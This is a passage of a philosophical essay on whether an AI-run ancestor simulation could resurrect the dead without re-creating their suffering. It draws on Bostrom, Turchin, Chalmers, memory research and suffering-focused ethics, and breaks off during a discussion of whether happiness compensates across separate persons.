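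During the exchange, Turchin asked his Twitter followers what kind of simulation they would create. Of the 11 who had voted, eight wanted conscious inhabitants whose suffering was blocked above some level, two wanted conscious inhabitants with no such limit, none wanted unfeeling characters, and one would not create a simulation. The critic pointed out that most of Turchin's followers are interested in futurism and AI. But such people are the most likely to support a resurrection simulation, and most of those who voted did not want a fully faithful one.

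Whether blunting spares anyone depends on how the AI calculates the pain's effects. If it calculates everything the burning woman's brain does, neuron by neuron, she feels the fire, because the plan assumes that the right computational structure is enough for experience. On that assumption, the AI cannot keep the whole structure and remove only the experience. Chalmers defended a similar conclusion in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on insisting that the pain was as bad as ever, so it would be very strange if the pain had been fading.

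The AI must therefore calculate the blunted stretch more crudely, perhaps from statistics on how burns usually change people's memories, fears and tempers. A table of statistics almost certainly feels nothing, but it describes only the average patient. Adding detail about this particular woman improves the prediction but also makes the calculation more like her brain, and nobody knows how much detail it would take for the calculation to feel pain. Bostrom assumes that copying a brain down to its synapses is enough for experience, but this does not imply that anything coarser is painless.

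Anaesthesia is a safer method. The AI could give the simulated woman a simulated anaesthetic while an unfeeling puppet lay in her bed and groaned in front of her sister and the curate. Turchin also mentions a physical version of the simulation, like the film *The Truman Show*, in which living people with biological brains would act out history while tiny robots regulated their minds. The robots could block the pain signals. An unconscious patient feels no pain, so neither method requires a theory of which computations are conscious. But the patient also forms no memories of the fire, so the AI would have to write them in.

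The AI could also do without her memories of the fire, because the fire came at the end of her life. It could copy her mind on the morning of the fire, wake the copy in the afterlife and leave the puppet to burn. The woman would lack her last three days. Plenty of people cannot remember the car crash that put them in hospital, and we still consider them the same people. However, this does not help with a famine she lived through at the age of ten, because she spent the rest of her life as someone who had nearly starved.

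### Memories of pain that nobody felt

The critic asked why a friendly AI would plant memories of pain instead of removing the pain. The best answer is that the woman has to behave like someone who went through it. If she had forgotten the famine, she might waste food and write different letters. Turchin says that her memories could be computed without putting her in pain, and that a memory of intense suffering is not itself intense.

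Memories of pain also leave out much of the pain. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and then judge the whole procedure. These judgments depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure had lasted. An AI might therefore be able to write a convincing memory of a famine without knowing what most of its hours were like.

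Experiments on mice show that scientists can alter memories directly. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez and colleagues let genetically modified mice explore a box, and the brain cells active during that time became sensitive to light. They then moved the mice to a second box and shocked their feet while using light to reactivate those cells. The mice later froze in fear in the first box, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third, unfamiliar box.

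The mice had learned to fear the wrong place, but the shocks were real. Vetere and colleagues came closer to what blunting requires in *Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience* (2019). They trained mice without a smell or a shock, by stimulating the nerve cells that respond to one particular smell together with a pathway that carries aversion. The mice later avoided the real smell. Even so, the mice may have found the stimulation unpleasant, and avoiding a smell is much simpler than remembering a famine. An AI could change any connection in a simulated brain, which no laboratory can do in a mouse, but it would still have to know which connections to change, perhaps from scans of people who had really gone hungry.

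If it succeeds, the philosophical term "quasi-memory" helps to describe what the woman would have. Sydney Shoemaker defined it in *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) as being like ordinary memory, except that the experience may have been somebody else's. You quasi-remember an experience if you seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and your apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane seems to remember a visit to Venice that only Paul made. She can trust the memory as a record of what Venice was like without believing that she went there.

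Quasi-memory matters here because it allows a recreated woman to remember the original's life truthfully, even if we doubt that they are the same person. But a computed memory of the fire barely qualifies as quasi-memory. The parish clerk wrote that the original woman died of burns because she did, and the AI writes the memory because of the clerk's entry, so the memory is indirectly connected to the real fire, but only through the fact that she burned. How the room looked and what she called out to her sister would come from the AI's knowledge of other fires, much as they would in a historical novel.

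A re-run would give the woman a genuine memory of the simulated fire, but that fire has the same indirect connection to the fire of 1850. If she remembers a burning curtain that was not there in 1850, her memory is equally inaccurate whether she watched a simulated curtain burn or the AI made one up.

A commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* asked whether someone with exactly your pattern but a different causal history would be you. The reply was that a stored mind is a string of bits, and bits carry no record of how they were produced. If causal history doesn't matter, a computed memory is as good as a felt one. If it does matter, a re-run also has the wrong history, because it takes place in a computer centuries after the real fire. The pain is necessary only if a memory must come from a felt experience but a repeat of the original experience is enough, and it is hard to see why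 anyone would believe that.

A better objection is that the woman would be wrong about her own life, since she would believe she had felt something she had not. But the simulators also deceive her in a re-run, by letting her think it is 1850. In the afterlife they could tell her which of her memories they had computed and offer to remove them.

### Tossing a coin for a toothache

Sometimes the only lasting effect of a pain is a decision. Turchin gives the example of a person who has a toothache all night and must then decide whether to pay for an implant. No record of the decision survives. The AI could easily find out what the person would choose by simulating the whole night, or it could skip the night and choose at random.

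A coin toss involves no feelings, so this method clearly spares the sufferer, but the AI will sometimes get the decision wrong. With even odds, half of the recreated people will have made the wrong choice. After ten such nights, only one in 1,024 will have made all ten choices as the original did, and after thirty, only about one in a billion. Turchin answers, as he does for John Smith and John Simpson, that AIs in other worlds will create the versions this AI misses, but without those other worlds the AI is just guessing.

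The AI can guess better by using a weighted coin. If nine in ten people with that kind of toothache and that much money would pay for an implant, it can give the implant a 90% chance. If a dentist's bill has survived, it doesn't need to guess.

The method works less well when pain has many connected effects. A hungry winter might stunt a girl's growth, make her hoard food and turn her against an uncle who refused to help. If the AI chose each effect at random, they might not fit together. MakoYass's objection to random minds applies here on a smaller scale. Turchin's answer was to randomise the life and let the traits follow from it, but in this case that would mean simulating the hungry winter.

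### Running history backwards

Some supporters of ancestor simulation propose running it in reverse. A future civilization would measure the present state of the Earth as precisely as physics allows and calculate backwards to earlier states. It would reach each person at the end of their life, after their suffering, and could wake them then.

Cannell considers reversal in *Resurrection through simulation* because some people think his own plan would require it. He agrees that reversing everything would be hopeless, since the AI would need complete information about all the Earth's matter and all the light that has ever escaped into space. He expects even guessing at random would probably take fewer resources, because a human mind contains a tiny amount of information compared with a planet.

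Even if reversal were practical, it might still make people suffer again. The AI could reach the woman of 1850 without re-running the fire, since it would arrive at her death first. But by then it would have run everybody who lived after her from death to birth, including everyone in both world wars. Their brains would pass through the same states in the opposite order. We do not know whether they would feel everything again. If what people feel depends only on the state their brain is in, they would, and they would not notice the direction, because at each point they would remember what came earlier in their lives and nothing of what the computer had just calculated. If experience instead requires earlier brain states to cause later ones, perhaps nobody would feel anything.

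The claim that the suffering would already be over is also less comforting than it sounds. The suffering is also over for someone who wakes after an ordinary re-run, but they had to go through it first.

Turchin says that the AI may run the simulation backwards, from known outcomes to the past. He seems to mean that it would infer causes from evidence, starting with a surviving letter, working out what could have led the woman to write it, and continuing back from there. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* suggests doing this across generations. Your grandparents' behaviour influenced you, so simulators could adjust the simulated grandparents until the simulated version of you wrote the same social media posts that you did.

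Much of this reasoning might need only an outline of events, with no simulated brain to suffer through them. But an outline leaves a lot open. A cheerful letter might come from a happy woman or from an unhappy one who did not want to worry her sister. To tell which, the AI would need a fuller model of her, and the fuller the model, the more likely it is to feel something.

### Working out the mind directly

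The last way to avoid the pain is to infer the finished mind without simulating the life. Besides adjusting a general model of a person or continuing their writings, Turchin mentions two harder methods. The AI could treat the mind as an unknown mathematical function and try to work it out from its inputs and outputs, which he compares to breaking a cipher. Or it could use every trace the person left as evidence for or against hypotheses about who they were.

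The second method would require extremely high intelligence. Simulating history needs vast computing power, but Turchin thinks a mildly superintelligent AI could do it, and that such an AI would be easier to build and safer because it would be more predictable. If a civilization chose the simulation for these reasons, the people inside would suffer partly to keep the people outside safe. A civilization that already had a trustworthy superintelligence could not justify the simulation this way.

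Turchin has become more hopeful about direct inference since he wrote the paper. The paper's example of a program that could imitate an author's style was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In the exchange of about 2025, the critic asked why the AI could not resurrect everyone straight into a world without suffering. Turchin replied that, in his model, nobody can come back without first reliving their life. He then conceded, and the critic agreed, that this might not be true, because current language models can make good models of past people without re-running their lives.

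If Turchin's concession is right, nobody needs a re-run. Recent research gives a fair idea of how good such models are. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models, which then answered survey questions on the participants' behalf. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the models matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of their own answers, that would be a match of 68%. Models given only demographic details scored about 70% on the same scale, so the interviews added about 15 points.

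A larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Models built from it predict answers they have not seen with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the human benchmark. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used the data to reconstruct 12 behavioural experiments and found that the models could reproduce people's average behaviour while providing little information about who would differ from the average. Randomly reassigning the models' answers to the wrong people would leave the averages unchanged. This weakness may not matter to a market researcher, but a resurrection would have to reproduce how a person differs from everyone else.

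More information about a person does not reliably solve this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used 500 answers per person to predict 88 others, and concludes that the difficulty lies more in knowing which earlier answers matter for a new question than in the amount of information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the errors. People with unusually high or low scores were harder to imitate than people near the middle. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were already old, so newer ones may well do better.

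A model that scored perfectly on such tests would still fall far short of recreating a mind. The answers to sixty questions with five options each hold at most 139 bits of information, compared with roughly 10^11 bits in the lower estimate for a mind. Two women who married different men could give the same 60 answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every model of this kind "by design a lossy representation" and explains that it behaves as a similar person might have, but compensating the woman who burned would require recreating her in particular.

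*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to model a person by giving a language model a book-length list of facts about them and improving it with their feedback. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* reports an attempt to do this for Kiriluk after his death, with his mother's permission. The model is set in a virtual garden, because he was interested in engineering paradise, and restarts itself every half hour to plan its next action. It also forgets things and keeps returning to his unfinished PhD, and someone has to correct its errors every day. Nobody had to suffer to create the afterlife of sorts that the post describes, but whether the model is Kiriluk remains an open question.

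The woman of 1850 left two letters and cannot give feedback. A language model could use the letters to imitate a plausible Victorian correspondent, but almost everything it wrote about her would come from other people. It is also unclear whether such a model would feel anything. If it would not, building it would cause no suffering, but it would not bring her back either.

Language models seem more useful as stand-ins. One could speak for the puppet in the woman's bed while she was unconscious. It could also help the AI estimate how a painful episode had affected her. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this estimate would be wrong in places, because the model might know how people usually react to hunger but not how she did.

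### The lives that do not match

If direct inference fails, the simulators have to find the right life by trying many wrong ones. Statisticians use a similar method, called approximate Bayesian computation, when they can simulate a process but cannot calculate how likely it was to produce what they observed. Geneticists, for example, use it to estimate how large a population used to be. They pick a plausible history at random, simulate it and compare the result with the DNA of living animals. They keep the history only if the match is close enough. After many tries, the histories they have kept show which pasts are most probable.

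To resurrect someone, the simulators would pick plausible genes, parents and events, run the life and compare it with the records. If one life in 1,000 fits, they discard 999 on average for each one they keep. Geneticists who use this method lose only computer time, but if simulated people are conscious, 999 people live and suffer for each match the simulators find.

One in 1,000 is also very optimistic if the woman's letters, which run to about 6,000 characters, have to match word for word. Even if the AI could predict her writing so well that each character held only one bit of surprise, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 2^6,000. The simulators would have to accept letters with much the same meaning, or steer her as she wrote.

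Better records make the problem worse because each run has more details to match. Matching a life recorded in ten thousand social media posts is much harder than matching one recorded in a single parish entry. For the distant past, *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* suggests sampling many different lives and keeping only the broad course of history consistent. Few of those runs would fail, but they would mostly produce people who never existed.

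Simulating everyone together also produces many more failed runs. If one person doesn't match the records, as when the sister fails to write her letter, the simulators discard the whole village. If ten villagers each have an independent one in ten chance of matching their records, all ten will match in only about one run in ten billion.

The simulators could save the 999 women from the failed runs instead of deleting them, and give each of them an afterlife. They would owe the women at least that, because they created them and let them suffer for a purpose that did not benefit them. The afterlife would have to be good enough that each woman would accept her simulated life in order to have it, which is the same standard the Mu'tazilites applied to God. She would also want her sister and her children there, so the simulators would have to save everyone in the village from each failed run.

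Cannell has a further reason to save them. *Resurrection through simulation* counts a close match as a partial success, and by that standard a woman who wrote nearly the right letters is very nearly the right woman. It would be odd to value the one who matched for her resemblance to the original and delete another because she wrote "Tuesday" instead of "Wednesday".

The simulators can reduce the suffering by choosing when to check. Both letters came before the fire, so the simulators could stop every failing run before anyone burned. They could not avoid repeating the hungry winters of her childhood this way, because those came before she could write.

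Simulators who check in stages also discard far fewer lives. Suppose they check a simulated woman against the records at ages 10, 20 and 30, and she has a one in ten chance of passing each check. If they run every life to 30 before checking, they need 1,000 lives on average, or 30,000 years of experience, to find one that passes all three. If they instead save her mind after each check she passes and restart from there, they need about ten runs of ten years at each stage, or 300 years in total, of which they discard 270. They stop 27 runs instead of discarding 999 lives run to 30, but in nine of those 27 she is a child of ten.

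The simulators could reduce the number further by training a neural network on finished runs to predict which genes and upbringings lead to which records, then trying only the promising ones. If this raised the share of lives that fit from one in 1,000 to one in ten, they would discard nine lives for each one they kept. The training runs would be lives too, but if a million were enough to recover all 110 billion dead, they would add only one life for every 110,000 people recovered. Data from living volunteers might make these training runs unnecessary.

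A good enough network would pick the right life at the first attempt, and nobody would be discarded. To do that, it would have to predict how each life would turn out before any life was run. The simulators would then have little reason to run even the life they meant to keep.

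## Does repeating the same pain add to the suffering in the world?

Simulators who can't avoid or reduce the pain might still deny that a re-run makes anything worse. A commenter under *Resurrection through simulation* writes, "Historical suffering already happened and making copies of it doesn't make it worse." If that is right, simulators can give the woman of 1850 her afterlife without adding to the suffering in the world.

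The sentence combines two separate arguments. The first is that past pain is fixed, so nothing anyone does now can add to it. The second is that an experience exactly like an earlier one is not an additional experience, or at least not one worth counting.

### Pain that has already happened

Repeating the same pain adds to the suffering in the world. The woman burned in the fire of 1850 was in pain for three days. Re-running those days brings the total to six, and the simulators could have avoided the additional three. The fact that nobody can undo the original fire doesn't excuse repeating the pain it caused. Similarly, a dentist who drilled a tooth without anaesthetic on Monday can't justify doing it again on Friday by saying that the patient has already had the pain.

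The commenter asks why it should matter morally when a program runs. It probably shouldn't, but then three days of burns in a computer a thousand years from now are as bad as three days of burns in 1850. The commenter also says that past people will always be suffering in a timeless sense, and that all we can do is give them an end to it. But if all times are equally real, the simulators still decide whether history as a whole contains one fire or two.

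A new run is therefore a new event with its own effects on welfare, unless we have some reason to think the two fires involve only one experience.

### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two atom-for-atom identical brains in the same conscious state. The duplication view holds that two experiences occur, which feel exactly alike, while the unification view holds that only one occurs, with both brains as its physical basis. Bostrom treats the question of who is having the experience as separate, since one person might have two identical experiences, or two people might share one. A defender of re-runs therefore cannot show that there is only one pain by showing that the simulated woman is the original woman.

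Bostrom supports duplication with an ethical argument. If the unification view is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so concern about suffering gives no reason not to make the copy. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did. On the unification view, each possible pain would then exist exactly once, so we could never cause or prevent one.

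He adds an argument about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will wrongly get 3.1 because of faulty instruments or hallucinations. We can trust our reading because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, this difference disappears, and our reading is no longer evidence of the true temperature.

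In a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, a contributor called Bruno dismissed the ethical argument as "wishful thinking". He thought that ethics could survive even if all experiences occur, because some histories are rarer than others. A view can have terrible implications for ethics and still be correct, but the argument about evidence is harder to dismiss in this way. Our reasons for believing in an infinite universe come from astronomical observations, so anyone who also accepts the unification view weakens their evidence that the universe is infinite.

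Bostrom's appeal to intuition is less convincing. He says that on the unification view, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence that has already occurred elsewhere. A supporter of unification can reply that your brain is one of the places where the experience occurs, so it produces experience throughout.

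### Counting kinds of experience

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff holds roughly that view. In *One Self* (1990), he describes a mad scientist who has put your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, and gives both the same stimulation. The scientist swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time, and after each swap you seem to have stayed where you were. But the result is the same as if he had picked up the two whole brains and exchanged them, in which case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff concludes that there was only one experience all along, and that it was at both ends of the table.

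Bostrom replies that on the duplication view, there is a separate experience at each end of the table throughout, so the number of experiences is the same whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their material. This seems right, because the puzzle is about which brain is yours, and Bostrom has already set that question aside.

Zuboff's better argument compares experiences to books. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel, with one Huck. He thinks an experience is like the novel and exists whole in every brain that has it, across time as well as space. If so, the fire of 1850 and an exact re-run centuries later would be a single experience. But pain may be more like a performance than a novel. An orchestra that plays the same symphony on two evenings has played one work but given two performances. The comparison with a novel therefore helps only someone who already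 thinks pain is like the work rather than the performance.

Zuboff later went further and concluded that all conscious beings are the same person. He thinks self-interest should therefore extend equally to all sentient beings. Simulators who agreed with him would regard the woman's burns as their own, which would give them a reason not to recreate the fire.

The position of the commenter under Cannell's post is harder to answer with Bostrom's arguments. When somebody cited Bostrom's paper, the commenter largely accepted that copying a brain duplicates the experience, but doubted that the number of copies matters. The commenter thought what matters is which types of experience exist. The commenter was happy at the time of writing and did not think a server running a few hundred exact copies of that happiness would improve the world much.

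Many people share the intuition about happiness. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we live in one of 100 identical simulations whose operators are running out of money. They can keep one going for certain, or take a 1% chance of saving all 100 and otherwise lose them all. Either way, the expected number of survivors is one. Dai prefers the certainty, because losing 99 identical copies seems to matter little as long as one survives. He admits that this conflicts with utilitarianism, which would give each copy full value, and that he doesn't know how to resolve the conflict.

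The intuition changes if the simulations contain only pain. Suppose each of the 100 simulations contains an identical woman in flames, and somebody offers to shut down 99 of them. If extra copies of the same experience don't matter, this does no good, since the same agony will still exist in the last simulation. Yet most people would accept the offer at once. In Dai's case, we may be trying to save the last copy of something irreplaceable, and we have no such reason to preserve agony. One of Dai's commenters warns that our intuitions evolved in a world where nobody could copy people, so perhaps we should not trust either reaction very far.

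Others do think that repeating good things adds value. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) asks whether a cosmos in which everything happens twice is twice as good, and recommends celebrating the possibility that ours repeats forever. *The Saturation View* describes a middle position in which near-duplicates of a life or an experience add less and less value to the world. If the same discount applied to pain, a re-run would add some suffering, but less than the original fire did. However, many women in 1850 burned when their dresses caught fire, and their experiences must have been quite similar. A discount large enough to excuse the re-run might also make the later victims of ordinary fires matter less than the earlier ones.

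The commenter also considers an infinite universe, where every type of mind already exists. If only types matter, nothing we do there could make the world better or worse. The commenter is willing to accept this, but it would remove the reason for resurrecting anybody, because every happy afterlife would already exist. The commenter also suggests that we should care about the proportion of a person's possible futures in which their suffering ends. That would make numbers matter again, so the commenter would need a reason to count futures but not pains.

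### Splitting a computer in two

If two brains can have two identical experiences, there should be a point when one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a conscious mind and its virtual surroundings. Someone draws an imaginary line along the middle of every wire, slides insulation in along it, then pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same program. The imaginary line changes nothing, and the halves are already working separately before they are pulled apart, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before then, if something had blocked the top half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the bottom half. Afterwards, the two halves would run differently if they received different input.

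Engineers could also split the computer gradually. If they doubled each component but rejoined the signals after each one, there would still be only one experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to feel anything. As the signals ran separately through longer stretches of circuitry before rejoining, parts of the experience would start to occur twice. For instance, the woman's pain might occur twice, while the sound of her sister's voice occurred once.

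If leaky insulation makes every component work partly as one and partly as two, Bostrom thinks the whole experience may occur more than once but less than twice. Similarly, a single computer whose unreliable parts happened to get every step right might contain 0.85 of a mind. A pain reduced from 1 unit to 0.3 units in this way would feel exactly the same. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two. Bostrom points out that the unreliable computer raises the problem of fractional experience even without a duplicate, which weakens that problem as an objection to duplication.

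This weakens Chalmers's argument that pain would not fade as chips replaced neurons. Bostrom answers that the quantity of pain could shrink while its quality stayed the same, so the person would notice no change. He does not claim that this would happen with chips. Unreliable hardware would also be a hopeless way to spare the woman. If each operation had a 99% chance of going right, a run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts, and a brain needs far more operations every second.

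Operators sometimes run the same program on two machines at once, so that any difference in their outputs reveals a fault. On the duplication view, checking a re-run of the woman's fire in this way would double her pain.

The number of computations a machine is running is not always obvious. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) considers the clusters of chips that run large language models, which interweave the calculations for many conversations. He supposes that one such calculation would be conscious on its own, and finds it coherent to say either that a cluster contains many minds or that it contains at most one, with no clear way to decide. Simulators who interwove thousands of lives on shared chips would have the same difficulty adding up the pain.

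### When a replay is an experience

Playing a film of a fire doesn't burn anyone. A LessWrong post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, asks whether the same is true of a recorded brain, by way of five cases:

1. Somebody seizes a man called John Smith, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body to their earlier state.
2. They run a detailed simulation of his brain being tortured for ten seconds, over and over.
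3. They store every step of that simulation on disk, then load the steps into memory one after another.
4. They do the same with an encrypted record whose key they have lost.
5. They use a key as long as the record itself, which makes the stored data indistinguishable from random noise.

The post's author is sure that torturing John Smith is wrong and that writing random noise to memory is harmless, but cannot tell at what point between the two the act stops being wrong.

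Several commenters argue that replaying a recording adds no suffering, because the computer worked out the torture when it made the record and loading the results works out nothing new. Bostrom's copper-wire example suggests a test, which is to change one moment and see whether later moments change. If somebody put out the fire in a simulation at noon, the woman would feel relief a minute later. Altering the noon frame of a recording would leave her still burning in the next frame, because no frame depends on the one before it. On this account, encrypting the record makes no moral difference, since there was no experience in the record to begin with.

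One commenter raises an objection from the paper *Counterfactuals Can't Count*. Two computers could go through exactly the same steps even though one contains extra code that never runs. If experience depends on what would have happened under other conditions, the unused code could affect what the computer feels, which is hard to believe. Some people in the thread took such problems as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for experience, but the resurrection plan assumes that it is.

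Some cases fall between a recording and a simulation. A computer could look up a brain's next state in one giant table of precomputed answers, or it could use smaller tables for each region, neuron or logic gate. Looking up the state of the whole brain is much like playing a recording. Looking up the output of every gate is just a slow way to run the simulation, and no table size between the two stands out as the point where feeling begins.

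This matters for simulators who have to repeat parts of a life. Once they have calculated a winter of hunger, they could replay the stored result in later runs instead of calculating it again, and probably nobody would go hungry a second time. The person would still suffer during the first calculation. The woman of 1850 left no recording, so her simulators would have to calculate the fire. A recording of her last three days alone would fill about 31 zettabytes (31 billion terabytes), at the post's estimate of 120 petabytes for each second of brain activity.

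### An excuse for exact repeats only

Even if the unification view is true, only an exact repeat adds no suffering. The simulators do not know which curtain the woman was looking at, what she called out or what she thought about on the second night. If the simulated woman fears for a child whom the original never had, her experience is new and adds to the suffering in the world on either view.

A defender could reply that experiences are coarser than brain states, so a few missing details may not matter. Perhaps at the height of the pain the woman noticed nothing but the burning, and the simulation could match that moment. But then it would probably also match moments in the lives of many other people who have burned to death. If a match is enough to show that a repeated pain adds no suffering, anyone who set fire to a stranger now could claim that the worst moments added none. Requiring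 a more detailed match would avoid this, but the re-run would not meet that standard.

Because Cannell accepts inexact recreations, he cannot rely on unification, which applies only to exact copies of an experience. A simulated woman might be close enough to the original to count as her and still feel a pain that nobody has felt before. Exact simulations may be possible for people whose brains were scanned, but those people do not need a re-run.

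The unification view is more useful for repeats within the project. A computer can run exactly the same simulated childhood twice, and if the view is true, the second run adds no pain. Discarded runs would then add less suffering wherever they began identically. However, simulators who saved minds at each check would not need to repeat the childhood.

Unification would also make exact repeats of happiness worthless. An afterlife that repeated the woman's best day a million times, wiping her memory each night, would be worth no more than one such day. The philosopher Ben Bramble defends the related view that, within a single life, purely repetitious pleasures add nothing to a person's welfare. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) challenges him on whether the same is true of pains. If repeated pains still count, he has to explain why pleasures are different. If they don't, an eternity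 of pleasure can be no better for someone than an eternity of suffering.

For the same reason, Turchin's copying scheme would need each copy's relief to differ slightly. But if the copies' agony also differed slightly, each copy's pain would count separately too, so his first version would be harmless only if all 1,000 copies burned in exactly the same way as the original.

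## Can a happy afterlife make up for agony?

Anyone who would burn the woman of 1850 again to give her an afterlife has to believe that happiness can make up for agony, and so does anyone who hopes to compensate her for the first fire. Classical utilitarians believe that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. Other philosophers hold that some suffering is too bad for any happiness to outweigh, or that happiness makes up for suffering only when the same person has both.

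### Paying for pain with happiness

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. If an hour of burning counts as −1,000 and a pleasant day as +1, a person who burns for an hour and then has 1,001 pleasant days ends with a total of +1. People seem to reason this way when they have a tooth out, train for a marathon or decide to give birth a second time. If some number of pleasant days can outweigh a bad hour, and a larger number can outweigh a worse one, a long enough happy afterlife could apparently make up for any suffering.

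The last step doesn't follow, because a man may be willing to sell his coat and his house but not his daughter at any price. Also, the pains people accept in ordinary life are mostly ones they know they can bear.

Even if enough happiness can outweigh any pain, the amount needed may be very large. In Part X of the philosopher David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo says that an hour of pain can often outweigh a month of our "common insipid enjoyments". At that rate, it would take six years of ordinary contentment to outweigh the woman's 72 hours of burns, or twelve if the afterlife also had to make up for the first fire. A million years would be far more than enough. But somebody else might think that it takes a trillion years of bliss to outweigh one second of burning. Three days would then require about 260 quadrillion years, and a million years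 would outweigh only a millionth of a second. A person can therefore believe that enough happiness could always outweigh agony and still reject every re-run that anyone is likely to propose.

### Suffering that nothing outweighs

The lexical view is named after the way dictionaries order words, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. On this view, we should compare outcomes by how much extreme suffering they contain, and consider happiness only when they contain equal amounts.

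The philosopher Magnus Vinding defends a view of this kind. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022), he recalls that he used to be a classical utilitarian who wanted to maximise happiness minus suffering. His *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that we can value happiness and still deny that it outweighs intense suffering, or even the worst parts of a fairly good life. His main argument, which he makes elsewhere, is that people in extreme suffering find it unbearable and would give up anything to end it. He thinks we should side with them rather than with people who judge their agony while comfortable themselves.

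The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes a related view, that ethics is about solving problems. If nobody creates a happy person, nobody is troubled by the lack, whereas the burning woman is a real victim. Creating a good state in one place also does not undo a bad state elsewhere.

One could reply that people in agony are poorly placed to judge anything. Many women in labour have sworn never to have another child and then had one. A defender of the lexical view could answer that the later decision is no more reliable, because the woman no longer feels the pain and has forgotten much of it. Her judgment in labour shows how bad the pain is, but it is less clear that it settles whether later happiness could make up for it.

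In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that a lexical view about whole lives follows from claims many people accept. One is that, say, ten billion tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Another is that enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

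The first step is to show that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. For any number of happy lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs the happy ones, however many there are.

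Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. If humanity survives, somebody will almost certainly have a tortured life, so the view seems to make extinction desirable. He considers avoiding this implication by saying that some lives are so good that they could justify any number of slightly bad ones.

His argument ranks whole lifetimes. It counts against burning the woman again and then discarding her, but not against re-running the fire if a million good years follow, because her life may then be very good on the whole. A lexical view rules out the re-run itself only if it applies to episodes within a life, as Vinding's can.

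### A sequence of slightly milder pains

The standard objection to any such threshold uses a sequence of small steps. Suppose that no amount of happiness could outweigh three days of burns. Most of us would say that a very slightly milder pain lasting a thousand times as long is worse. We can keep making the pain a little milder and much longer until we reach an itch that lasts for an immense time. If every pain in the sequence is worse than the one before, the itch is worse than the burns. But enough happiness could surely outweigh the itch, so it could outweigh the burns too.

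A defender of the lexical view has to reject one of the steps and hold that an hour of one pain is worse than a billion years of another that is barely milder. On this view, a person choosing between them would have to accept the billion years, though she could hardly tell the two pains apart.

The defender may say that the steps are not as small as they look. People can sit in a hot bath for an hour, but a few degrees more would drive them out, because nerve endings that signal dangerous heat begin to fire. Pain may also change in kind when it becomes so bad that the sufferer cannot think about anything else. These replies work against a sequence of small changes in temperature, but they are weaker against a sequence of small changes in how the pain feels, unless no such sequence is possible.

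Critics can also argue by lowering the probability of agony in small steps. If no happiness outweighs extreme agony, it may seem that none outweighs even a one in a billion chance of it, and then nobody should ever cross a road to buy an ice cream. A defender who replies that tiny chances don't count has to explain how large a chance must be before it does.

Some people would place the threshold in time instead, so that happiness could make up for a minute of burning but not for a day. There would then be a particular minute of the woman's burning after which nobody could compensate her, which is no easier to believe. The sequence argument is a good reason to doubt sharp thresholds, but it doesn't settle how much happiness it would take to make up for agony. Somebody persuaded by it could still think that no afterlife could make up for the woman's burns.

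### One life or several

According to another view, happiness can outweigh suffering within a life but not across lives. John Rawls and Robert Nozick both objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A woman who endures the dentist's drill gets a healthy tooth in return. If a stranger endured it so that she could have the tooth, her happiness would not make up for his pain.

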